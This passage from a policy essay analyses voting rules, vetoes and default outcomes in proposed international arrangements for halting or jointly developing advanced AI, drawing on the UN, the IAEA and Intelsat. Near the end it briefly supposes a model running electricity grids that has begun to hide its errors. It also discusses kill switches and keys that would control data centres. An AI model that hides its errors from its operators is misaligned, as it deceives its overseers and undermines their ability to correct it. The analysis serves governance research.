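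The founders built in the larger limitation. Exempting the great powers brought them in, but it meant that neither the IAEA nor the NPT controlled the weapons of the states that had the most, or the arms race between them. The United States and the Soviet Union produced well over 50,000 nuclear weapons between the early 1950s and the mid-1980s, and when they agreed limits, they negotiated them directly with each other.

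### Intelsat's shrinking majority

Communications satellites were a strategic technology in the early 1960s, and only the United States could build and launch a commercial system. Its government wanted a single worldwide network under Western leadership. Other countries' telephone authorities controlled the foreign end of every international call, so an American satellite had little commercial use without their cooperation.

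The governments signed interim agreements in August 1964. Each member's share of the investment, the votes and the earnings depended on forecasts of its international telephone traffic:

- **United States:** 61 per cent, held by Comsat, a private company that Congress had authorised in 1962.
- **Western Europe:** 30.5 per cent in total.
- **Canada, Australia and Japan:** 8.5 per cent in total.

Countries that joined later could receive up to 17 per cent between them, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion. The American share of 61 per cent could therefore fall no lower than about 50.6 per cent (0.83 × 61).

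Comsat had a majority of the votes but could not make important decisions alone. These needed the largest member's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, or 73.5 per cent at the start. The other members had only 39 per cent between them, so the United States had a veto. Canada, Australia and Japan had too few votes to supply the 12.5 points, so the West Europeans could also block a decision, but only if they voted together. Their veto was weaker because, for some decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after sixty days, exactly what those three could supply.

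Comsat also managed the system, and American companies won most of the contracts. The Europeans accepted this partly because they had no alternative, but they secured a commitment to renegotiate, aimed at having permanent arrangements by 1970. The talks opened in 1969, when Intelsat had more than sixty members and was about to complete worldwide coverage.

The interim rules stayed in force until the members replaced them, so the default outcome favoured the United States, but it still gave way. The 1971 agreements, which took effect in 1973, tied each member's share to its actual use of the satellites and capped its vote on the board at 40 per cent. A proposal could pass with two-thirds of the weighted votes, or with the support of all but three governors, whatever their shares. With 40 per cent, the United States could still deny a proposal a two-thirds majority, but it could no longer stop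 one that all but three governors supported. A permanent staff replaced Comsat as manager.

By the 1980s the American share in Intelsat was about a quarter, too little to block a two-thirds vote alone. The formula reduced the share as other countries used the system more, so nobody had to strip the United States of its privilege. Article 108 of the UN Charter makes a similar adjustment on the Security Council almost impossible. The State Department official's 1944 suggestion of a veto that would expire or come up for review was closer to Intelsat's arrangement.

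Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which includes a plan for an international AI project modelled on Intelsat, treats Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology to the benefit of both the United States and its allies. The record supports this, but it is less clear that the voting rules were the main reason Intelsat succeeded, because its members were sharing a profit, and profit differs from security in several ways.

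Members could divide the earnings as finely as they liked, so they could always find a split that made joining profitable for each of them. They also did not need every country to join. A country that stayed out lost money and connections but did not endanger the rest, whereas one state with a secret bomb could have ruined the Baruch Plan for all the others. Cheating was also a minor problem, because it might cost the other members some revenue but would not endanger them, and they would have years to respond.

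Growth in traffic made it easier for the United States to accept a smaller share. If traffic rises tenfold, a quarter of the new total is about four times as much as 61 per cent of the old one. Military power is different, because a state whose share of the world's weapons falls from 61 to 25 per cent becomes less secure against its rivals, however many weapons it has added.

The arrangement did constrain America's partners. Members had to consult Intelsat before setting up separate international systems that might harm it economically. When France and West Germany built their own satellites in the early 1970s, the United States agreed to launch them only on condition that they did not compete with Intelsat commercially. This use of launch control to keep partners in Intelsat helped persuade European governments to develop their own rocket, Ariane, so that they would depend less on American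 launches.

The Soviet Union, the only rival great power with its own satellites, stayed out of Intelsat until 1991. Intelsat allocated votes in proportion to telephone traffic, which would have given the Soviet Union a tiny share because few of its citizens made international calls. In 1971 it founded a competing organisation, Intersputnik, with eight other socialist states, and each member had one vote. Intelsat still flourished, because a telephone network could work without Soviet participation.

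## How proposals for joint control of AI give weight to powerful states

Intelsat's members all wanted the same satellite network and argued mainly about their shares in it, but people who design joint control of advanced AI disagree about the goal. Some want states to stop anyone from building the most capable systems, and others want states to build them together. A ban fails if a state that can build the banned systems stays outside it, so its designers have to include rival states. A joint project can begin with friendly states if they have enough chips, money and researchers, although a rival may then race against it.

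### A halt run by two states

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to stop the race towards superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Its draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits the amount of computation that goes into training. It counts this in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform:

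- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** no training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that amount.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP:** training only with approval and monitoring.
- **Below 10²² FLOP:** no approval needed.

The parties would also have to move their larger groups of AI chips into monitored facilities. This would apply to any group more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

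An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would decide by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work, and either Council member could veto its decisions too. All other parties would have obligations but no vote, though the Council could invite some of them to its debates.

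The Institute justifies this with a version of the inclusion argument. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two states' interests therefore "must be accommodated", and together they could persuade or press nearly everyone else to join. States that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure, while those that stayed out would lose access to large numbers of AI chips and could face sanctions. The two leaders would thus make staying out less attractive, much as in Gruber's account of go-it-alone power.

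Consensus is easier with two members than with more. By the earlier count, one in four voting patterns passes a proposal when there are two veto holders, and one in 32 when there are five. The draft allows the Council to grow, but the Institute wants few states to have a say over changes so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

### What happens when the two disagree

Suppose developers find more efficient training methods, and China proposes lowering the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. If the United States refuses, the threshold stays at 10²⁴. It also stays there if the United States wants to raise it and China refuses.

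This default outcome may not be neutral. The Institute cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a training run at the old limit could produce a model that once needed nine times as much computation. Deadlock would therefore loosen the halt, and a state that wanted looser limits could get some of what it wanted by refusing to update them. To prevent this, the draft also bans research into better training methods. Inspectors would find that ban much harder to check than a ban on large data centres, since a few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to break it.

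The draft has a faster procedure for emergencies. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general can change a limit immediately for thirty days. For example, if the director-general lowered the ban threshold to 10²³ FLOP on 1 March, the old limit would return at the end of the month unless both Council members approved the new one. This gives the two governments some time to examine the evidence, but whichever is less worried can then restore the old limit by withholding its approval.

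Reversing that default, so that an emergency limit stayed in force until the Council agreed to remove it, would give the more cautious state the advantage. The 2015 Iran deal reversed the default for sanctions in a similar way. The draft also leaves unclear whether a Council member could cancel an emergency change before the thirty days are up, since each member has a general veto over the technical body's decisions.

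A monitored training run cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. If a French company wanted to train a translation model with 10²³ FLOP, for example, it would have to report its code and data to the technical body, and either country's inspectors could refuse the run or demand changes. This favours the more cautious state, but it would also let either state hold back a competitor, because the draft does not limit the grounds for refusal.

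France would have no such power over American or Chinese training. Even a seat on the Council would not automatically give France that power, because this article names the United States and China instead of referring to Council members. The UN Charter also names the permanent members of the Security Council.

| Decision | Who can block it | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Change a training limit | The United States or China | The old limit stays |
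| Keep an emergency limit beyond thirty days | The United States or China | The old limit returns |
| Start a monitored training run | American or Chinese inspectors | The run does not start |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | The United States or China, including the state under suspicion | No inspection |
| Amend the treaty | The United States or China | The text stays the same |
| Use force against a suspected violator | Nobody in advance | Any party may act |

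Appointing the director-general and adopting the budget presumably also need consensus, and the draft has no fallback if the Council can't agree. A Council member that wanted to weaken the halt without leaving could block either decision.

### Vetoes in one's own case

The draft does not require a party to abstain from votes about itself, so the United States and China could each block a short-notice inspection of their own sites. But if they agreed, they could send inspectors to any other party up to twenty times a year, and that party would have to open the site within 24 hours. The technical body could also order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities during training. On a plain reading, the United States and China could each veto a pause in their own country's training runs.

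Two other provisions reduce the protection these vetoes give. The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort, using their own intelligence services and everything the technical body learned. Any party with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could also, without a vote, take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. The Council would review the action afterwards, but a Council member that had acted could presumably block a finding against itself.

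Under the draft, the UN Charter's right of self-defence would be stretched to cover pre-emptive attacks on AI projects, and the parties would be asked not to retaliate against measured attacks. China could therefore veto an inspection of its own data centre but not an American strike on it. Its ability to strike back would protect it, but it has that without the treaty.

Smaller parties would have less say over amendments than they have under the UN Charter. Changes would take effect as soon as the Council agreed to them, and other states could only recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. The United States and China could therefore agree between themselves to change every other party's obligations.

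### Leaving an agreement or letting it end

The halt would have no end date. A party could withdraw on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, wording the draft takes from earlier arms-control treaties. During those 12 months it would have to show that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. It would have to destroy its large groups of chips and advanced chip-making equipment or hand them over to a Council-approved authority. Other parties could still use force against it after it left.

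For most states, these terms would make leaving worse than never having joined. A small state that disliked an amendment could escape it only by giving up its chips. The terms would constrain the United States or China only if the other could enforce them. A government that had decided to race for superintelligence would have little reason to surrender its data centres first. The Institute concedes that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Strict exit terms make a promise to stop more believable, but they also give a great power a reason not to join.

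Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends much looser terms. A cap on training computation would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not then agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. None of the earlier agreements Finke examined, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, set out conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most of their exit terms dealt with how one state could leave before the agreement had achieved its purpose.

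Under the Institute's draft, China could keep the halt in force for decades by refusing to lift it. Finke's terms include an end date, so China could instead end the cap after five years by refusing to extend it, without withdrawing or breaking any promise. Finke points out that developers who expected the cap to end could spend its last years preparing to expand. One variation would let a chosen group of signatories approve the move to the next phase, so signatories outside it would have no veto.

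Finke would also allow withdrawal on four months' notice, a figure based on how fast a state outside the agreement could catch up. In the example, most of the leading states have signed, but an outsider obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so with 12 months' notice the signatories would still be bound when the outsider started training. Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

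This reasoning is about states outside the agreement, but the short notice period for withdrawal would also help a signatory that wanted to race the others. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so four months' warning of an American withdrawal would do little to reassure China.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and disputes over withdrawals from other treaties. The naval treaty is a weak example because it let a party end it after about 14 years, with two years' notice, and Japan did so.

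### An American majority with a check by allies

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes weighted votes, like Intelsat's, for a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

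The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are important to the supply of advanced chips. Members would stop training the most capable models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. Ownership would be divided as follows:

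- **United States:** 52 per cent.
- **The other eight founders:** 15 per cent in total.
- **Later members:** 23 per cent, which countries and companies could buy in stages.
- **Countries in good standing:** 10 per cent. These countries would have to refrain from training the most capable models without permission and from attacking members.

Votes would be allocated by share of ownership, except that companies would not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions would include what the AI is trained to aim for, when to deploy a model, and whether to release its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy.

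The United States could block any major decision, since all the other members together would have only 48 per cent of the votes. Any four founders could also block one, because the remaining five would be too few to pass it. Each founder would count equally for this purpose, so New Zealand would have as much weight as Japan. If the eight allies had equal shares, four of them would hold only 7.5 per cent of the votes between them, but they could still stop the United States from setting the AI's aims.

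The nine founders would hold 67 per cent of the votes, just over two-thirds, so together they could carry a major decision against the rest of the world. If one ally with an equal share dissented, the other founders would have about 65 per cent and would need votes from outside the group.

These figures assume that all the ownership shares carry votes, but companies could own part of the project without voting. The plan is also unclear about whether the 10 per cent for countries in good standing would count. If the project counted only voting shares, the American position would be stronger:

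| Shares that carry votes | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| All except the 23% for later members, if companies bought all of it | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| The founders' shares only | 77.6% | 100% |

In the last two cases, the United States alone would have two-thirds of the votes. Only the requirement for six founders would restrain it on major decisions, and the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits that requirement. Under that draft, the United States could set the AI's aims over the objections of all eight allies, either alone or with the votes of later members. The omission may be an oversight, since the main proposal describes the limits on American power over major decisions as "meaningful". Any government negotiating from the draft would need to restore the requirement.

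### What a blocked decision leaves in place

If the members could not agree to deploy a model, it would stay unused, which is the cautious result. But enforcement is also a major decision, and failure to agree on it would favour the violator. The United States could veto action over a secret American project, because the plan has no rule requiring members to abstain from votes on their own conduct.

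The plan does not say what happens if the members cannot agree on the AI's aims. Once they had approved a set of aims, it would presumably stay in force until they approved another. But if they could not agree before the first large training run, training might have to wait, or the company might choose the aims itself. Waiting would strengthen the allies' veto, while letting the company choose would make the veto nearly worthless.

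Besides votes, Forethought proposes several measures to stop the United States from seizing the project once it had AGI. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding states would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six agreed. If each founder could use the switches alone, New Zealand would have more power to stop the project than any vote would give it.

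The voting rules would be temporary, like Intelsat's first agreements. Members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The plan has no provision for missing this deadline. If the temporary rules stayed in force, as Intelsat's did, the United States would keep its majority.

### Why the United States would join and China would not be a founder

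The plan gives the United States a majority so that it will be willing to join. Forethought thinks the likeliest alternative is that the United States dominates AI alone, through its companies or a government project. To make joining more attractive than dominating alone, allies could offer money, researchers and priority access to chips. They could also threaten to withhold the equipment that American chip supplies depend on, or to sell it to China instead. Forethought admits that such threats look unlikely today, but expects them to become more plausible if governments believe AGI is close. It also argues that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the plan asks so little of the United States.

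China is not a founder in Forethought's plan because Forethought presumes the United States would not accept it. The plan encourages China to join later, and keeps Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. China could buy at most 23 per cent of the project. Even with the votes of all the countries in good standing, it would have 33 per cent of the vote, slightly too little to block a two-thirds majority.

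If China stayed outside the project but stopped training the most capable models, it would receive a share of the profits, limited access to the project's AI and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it kept training them, members would cut it off from AI-related trade. The project would decide whether China was in good standing and would treat this as a major decision. China would therefore depend on the judgement of a group led by its main rival.

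Forethought also considered a project led by the United Nations. It expects that such a project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but less feasible and more vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. It accepts that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. Its plan offers the strongest state special terms to join, but does not offer them to the second strongest. This is coherent if the American-led group can stay well ahead. The Institute's halt could not leave China out, because it would fail if China kept training.

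### Designs without a great-power veto

Christoph (2024) argues in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* that the League failed because important powers were absent, it could not enforce its resolutions and the need for unanimity often paralysed it. The UN then brought in the major powers, but in Christoph's view their vetoes often produce deadlock. Christoph, who wrote the report for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, therefore wants to avoid both unanimity and concentrated vetoes. The League's record, however, gives only limited support for blaming unanimity.

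The proposed organisation would ban unauthorised work on AGI and run a shared research programme. In its assembly, countries with advanced AI would start with 100 votes each, a middle group with 50 each and the rest with 25 each. Companies and civil society groups would share 200 votes. Advanced countries would get extra votes for their technological contributions, and countries in the middle group would get them for population. Critical decisions would need two-thirds of the votes.

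The starting votes favour powerful states less than they appear to. Suppose the top group contained only the United States and China, with 40 countries in the middle and 150 at the bottom. The two countries would together hold 3.3 per cent of the assembly's 6,150 votes. To block a critical decision alone, the United States would need nearly 3,000 extra votes, even if no other country received any. Its influence would therefore depend almost entirely on the bonus for technological contributions, for which Christoph gives no formula.

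Another rule would stop any member or coalition from using more than 40 per cent of the votes. This presumably applies only to formal alliances, because if all states voting the same way counted as a coalition, no majority could pass anything. An alliance with 34 per cent could still block a critical decision, so the cap would have to be no higher than a third to prevent a veto by one bloc.

A smaller executive council would include the leading AI states, companies and rotating members, and would decide by qualified majority, without vetoes. But Christoph expects the UN Security Council to support enforcement against states that break the rules. So where enforcement is hardest, the United States, China or Russia could still veto action against itself, as in nuclear cases.

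Christoph also argues that states with advanced AI are unlikely to join unless the organisation protects their strategic interests and gives them a share of the leadership and benefits. Without a veto, the United States would have to trust that a majority would not use the ban on unauthorised AGI mainly against American companies. Giving the United States extra votes could reduce that worry, but a share of votes large enough to remove it would amount to a veto.

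In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes mostly replacing votes between governments with ownership of companies. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including rivals of the host country. One country's holdings might be limited to around 20 per cent. Bostrom argues that this would spread influence more widely than an American government project, which would exclude almost 96 per cent of the world's population, and that countries could set it up quickly under existing company law.

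Owning shares may bring little control. In Bostrom's example, each Class A share carries one vote and each Class C share a thousand. If a company had 100 shares, with China holding 20 of Class A, other investors 79 of Class A and a founder one of Class C, China would receive 20 per cent of the profits but only 1.8 per cent of the votes. The founder would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom gives these numbers only as an illustration and would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but his model would permit this outcome.

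The host government, probably the American one, would have a stronger position than any foreign shareholder. It could forbid a product or stop the development of more advanced models, as governments can with any company on their territory. This legal authority would work like a veto, although the proposal gives no great power a formal one. Bostrom wants the host to promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares.

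To make the promise more believable, Bostrom suggests giving other countries a "fractional veto" over American data centres. Each country would hold a digital key and regularly send a signed message, and the data centres would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the host would need continuing support from at least four countries, so at least six would have to stay silent to shut the data centres down. The host could get around this if its engineers managed to disable the mechanism.

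Bostrom writes that a chance to buy shares in the shared project is "certainly not enough" to make rivals give up their own AGI projects today, though it might make those projects smaller or less urgent. If racing became clearly and extremely dangerous, a rival might be willing to stop and rely on its stake in the shared project. For China, that would mean trusting the American government with a technology that could decide the balance of power between the two countries, in exchange for dividends and a minority vote.

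### What exists in 2026

Existing international bodies have much weaker powers than any of these designs would have. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels need to be independent enough for their science to be credible, but close enough to politics for governments to use it.

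The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, warned that there is currently no scientific guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel gives governments shared evidence but does not decide how they use it. The UN scheduled the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments would discuss such questions, for the following week in Geneva.

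China has gone further towards creating a permanent organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be based there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists China, Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the founding members and does not mention the United States. It describes an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and help make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". These aims do not include a halt or a joint project to build AGI, and the announcement mentions no voting rules or powers of inspection. Without the United States, the organisation could set standards and share technology among its members, but it could not limit the American companies that build many of the most capable models.

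The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Each government promised only to keep human control of its own weapons, so the agreement did not need a council, inspectors or a voting rule.

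## Whether the lesson of 1945 carries over to AI

A joint AI project or a halt to AI development would need a voting rule, unlike the promise Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons. The fourth claim in the inclusion argument is that these cases are similar enough to 1945 to justify again giving the strongest states special rights in exchange for taking part.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that a precedent can be useful even when the technologies are different, for instance as a warning about what will not work. Of the many differences between AI and collective security, the ones that matter for a great-power privilege concern whether the arrangement needs a given state, whether the privilege would change that state's decision about joining, what happens when the state blocks a decision,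 how long it will remain a leading power, and how likely it is to break the rules itself.

### Which states an AI agreement cannot do without

The United States and China come closest to being indispensable in a halt, because one leading developer outside it could build the system the others had agreed not to build. Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and the research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A country outside the agreement could therefore start from a model close to the frontier. But it would still need a very large number of chips to train a better one, so a halt needs fewer members than the availability of open-weight models might suggest.

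Joint control of AI needs some members that are not great powers. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out that TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands provide parts of the chip supply chain that nobody can currently replace. The Netherlands would not qualify for a permanent seat by the military standards of 1945, but its refusal to join a halt to AI development might damage the halt more than Russia's would.

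A standards body depends much less on great-power membership. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal under which an international organisation would certify states, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Countries with a large enough combined market could presumably start such a scheme without the United States, since American companies would still want to sell there. The scheme would have less reach without American membership, but it would not fail, so giving the United States a veto to secure its membership would concede a lot for something the other members could do without.

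Whether a slowdown needs China's participation is harder to say. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, argue that today's gap between American and Chinese models matters less than what it would become if American companies slowed down. They separate the capabilities that Chinese developers build themselves from those they derive from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The larger the derived part, the more an American slowdown would also slow China. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese developers increasingly use distillation, enough that it could undercut American limits on chip sales. If that is right, American companies could perhaps slow down for some months without a deal. But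 a halt lasting years would give Chinese companies time to replace what they had been getting from the United States.

### Governments that do not own the technology

The governments that received vetoes in 1945 commanded the armies that the Security Council was supposed to use, but frontier AI belongs mostly to companies. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked. He suggests that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, rather than between East and West or North and South.

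This adds people whose consent matters, though a treaty is still possible because a government can bind its companies by law. In 1919 Wilson wanted the United States to join the League, but the Senate kept it out. AI companies could similarly lobby against ratifying an AI treaty. A veto for the American government would do little to satisfy a company that objected to losing revenue. A share of the profits might do more, and Forethought would let companies invest in its proposed joint project partly to make the plan more acceptable to them.

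### Whether a privilege would answer the objection

A halt would require the United States to give up its lead in AI, and a veto would not restore it. On this view, a halt resembles the Article 10 guarantee and the Baruch Plan, where the great power objected to the obligations and voting rights were secondary.

The duty in Article 10 was fixed when a state signed, so no later vote could change it. But an AI treaty would have to change as the technology did. A government that accepted a limit on computation in 2027 would also be accepting a procedure for tightening that limit in 2028, and it would want a way to block changes it found unacceptable. Control over later decisions is therefore worth more to a state in an AI agreement than it was in the League, even though it does not remove the initial sacrifice.

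How much a privilege can achieve depends on what a state could expect if it stayed out of the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that could enforce agreements automatically, compares the value of an equal agreement with the prospect of winning a race. It finds that even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning may be better off joining, depending on how much it values winning and how likely it thinks catastrophe is. If the leader still prefers to race, the trailing state can offer concessions.

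A simplified version shows where concessions stop working. Let *W* be the value of winning and *d* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, with defeat and catastrophe both worth 0. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it expects 0.8 × (1 − *d*) × *W* from racing, and its rival expects 0.2 × (1 − *d*) × *W*. An agreement gives them a total value of 2 to divide.

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Leader's outside option | Rival's outside option | Result |
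|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20% | 0.96 | 0.24 | The leader accepts equal terms |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.08 | 0.27 | The leader joins in return for a small concession |
| 3 | 20% | 1.92 | 0.48 | No division of 2 satisfies both |

In the last case the two outside options add up to 2.4, so no seat, veto or payment could bring both states in. AI differs most from 1945 here, because a state that won a race to superintelligence might dominate the world, which no state could expect from staying out of the United Nations. Forethought describes a scenario in which American leaders take seriously the possibility that AI software becomes 100,000 times more efficient within a year. Such leaders would put a very high value on winning.

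Governments would probably also fear losing, and might think catastrophe more likely. Both fears make agreement easier, because if defeat or catastrophe counts as far worse than 0, governments can expect less from refusing a deal, and a bargain becomes possible again. A decisive lead therefore does not rule out joint control, but the outcome then depends on what governments believe about the danger, which a voting rule does not change.

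Nuclear history gives some support to the idea that shared fear matters. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what stability would mean. If they are right, offering privileges to the leading states will not make them want a deal, though it can settle the terms once they do.

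### What a blocked decision leaves behind

When a veto stopped the Security Council from acting, the result was sometimes terrible for the people concerned, as in Hungary in 1956. But inaction also kept the Council from starting a war between great powers, the outcome its founders feared most. For a body that controls AI, inaction would less often be acceptable.

A limit on training needs regular updating, because better methods would make it less effective while a deadlock blocked any change. Finke expects progress to continue even under a cap set below current practice.

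Shared control of an AI's aims would need agreement even more often. Members of a joint project would have to decide what the system should try to achieve, what those aims meant in unforeseen situations, and when engineers should correct it. They would have to revisit these decisions with each new model. Van der Merwe and Hadshar quote Gladwyn Jebb's judgement that until the great powers agreed on the essentials, "no international machine however perfect will ever work". The UN survived long periods without such agreement by leaving questions unsettled, but people running a powerful AI system have to settle its aims somehow or leave it switched off.

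If releasing a model could do irreversible harm, leaving it off may be the right result, and requiring every leading state to agree is a safeguard whose purpose is delay. This is probably the best argument for great-power vetoes in AI. It depends little on the inclusion argument, because it would justify giving vetoes to cautious states whether or not they were powerful.

The argument reverses once a system is running. Suppose a project's model already manages electricity grids in several countries and engineers find that it has begun to hide errors. A member that vetoed the correction would leave the faulty system running. The designers could deal with this by choosing what happens when members fail to agree, as the negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal did. For example, permission to run a model could lapse every three months unless the members renewed it, so that a veto would switch the system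 off.

That remedy would become weaker as countries came to depend on the model, because a threat to shut down an essential system is hard to believe. A member that relied on the model less than the others could also use each deadline to demand concessions. If a rival outside the project were close behind, members might feel unable to leave a model idle. The Security Council had no close parallel to these problems because it could adjourn without a decision.

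### How long the ranking would last

Estimates of the distance between American and Chinese AI vary with the measure:

- Epoch AI finds that since 2023 every model at the frontier of its capabilities index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in an evaluation by CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.
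- Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the top models "has closed almost completely". Business Today (2026) quotes the report as finding that the two countries have repeatedly exchanged the lead since early 2025, and gives the American lead in March 2026 as 2.7 per cent.
- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, put the gap at around 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record.
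- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned on 27 November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under tighter American controls on chips and distillation.

Some of these results are compatible, because a 3 per cent difference in test scores could take many months to close. They still conflict on whether China has ever held the lead. The ranking can also change with the ability tested. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, performed significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. A treaty that allocated seats by capability would first have to define capability, and each government would argue for the test on which it did best.

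There is still a case for naming the United States and China, because they are the two countries compared in all of these estimates. A treaty could give them equal status without deciding which was ahead. That might hold for the few years when a first agreement mattered most.

But the recent past gives little reason to expect a stable order for longer than that. According to DW (2026), China has gone from as much as five years behind to a few months behind. The order also depends on policy. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases and expects this to become a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. American officials can therefore influence the ranking that would determine China's share of power, which would give China good reason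 to refuse such a formula.

A gap in months is also a poor measure of a gap in power. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a seven-month lead gives slightly less than a twofold advantage in efficiency. If they improved 100,000-fold in a year, as in the scenario Forethought describes, the same lead would give an advantage of about 800-fold. Two states could be near equals when they signed a treaty and very unequal a year later, even if the gap in months stayed the same.

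### Privileges for the likeliest violators

Hull's plan of 1943 assumed that the four great powers would stay at peace with one another, so its drafters could hope that the next aggressor would be some other state. Under an AI halt, however, the members with vetoes would also be the main suspects, because the states that lead in frontier training are the ones best able to break a ban on it.

A veto over punishment would not necessarily do much harm, for the reasons Zaidi and Dafoe gave about atomic weapons. Finke also assumes that unless the members share some technical means of stopping one another's AI development, a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. Refusing a state a veto over punishment might then keep it out and gain the others very little.

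A veto over inspection would do much more harm than a veto over enforcement, because other members can respond to a secret project only if they discover it in time. The consultants of 1946 thought they would have about a year between the seizure of an atomic plant and a serious threat. The leading countries are perhaps seven months apart in AI, so a few months' delay over an inspection could use up most of the time available. The history therefore supports separating the two powers, so that a state might keep its veto over action against itself but have no vote on whether inspections take place.

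Even that division would need protection. Permanent members of the Security Council have mostly ignored their duty to abstain from votes on their own disputes. Routine inspections that need no vote, like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, would be harder to evade than a duty to abstain. Governments might also want inspections for their own sake, because a company could break the rules without its government's knowledge, and a government that feared the result would want to find out.

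### Privilege as a price and privilege as a right

One justification for giving a state more than an equal say is that it would otherwise stay out, and the other states are better off with it inside. The second is that the state deserves this privilege because of its power, contribution or responsibilities. The negotiators of the 1940s mixed the two. Hull's plan referred to the "exceptional responsibilities" of certain nations, and Senator Connally's point that the United States would provide most of the troops can be read either way.

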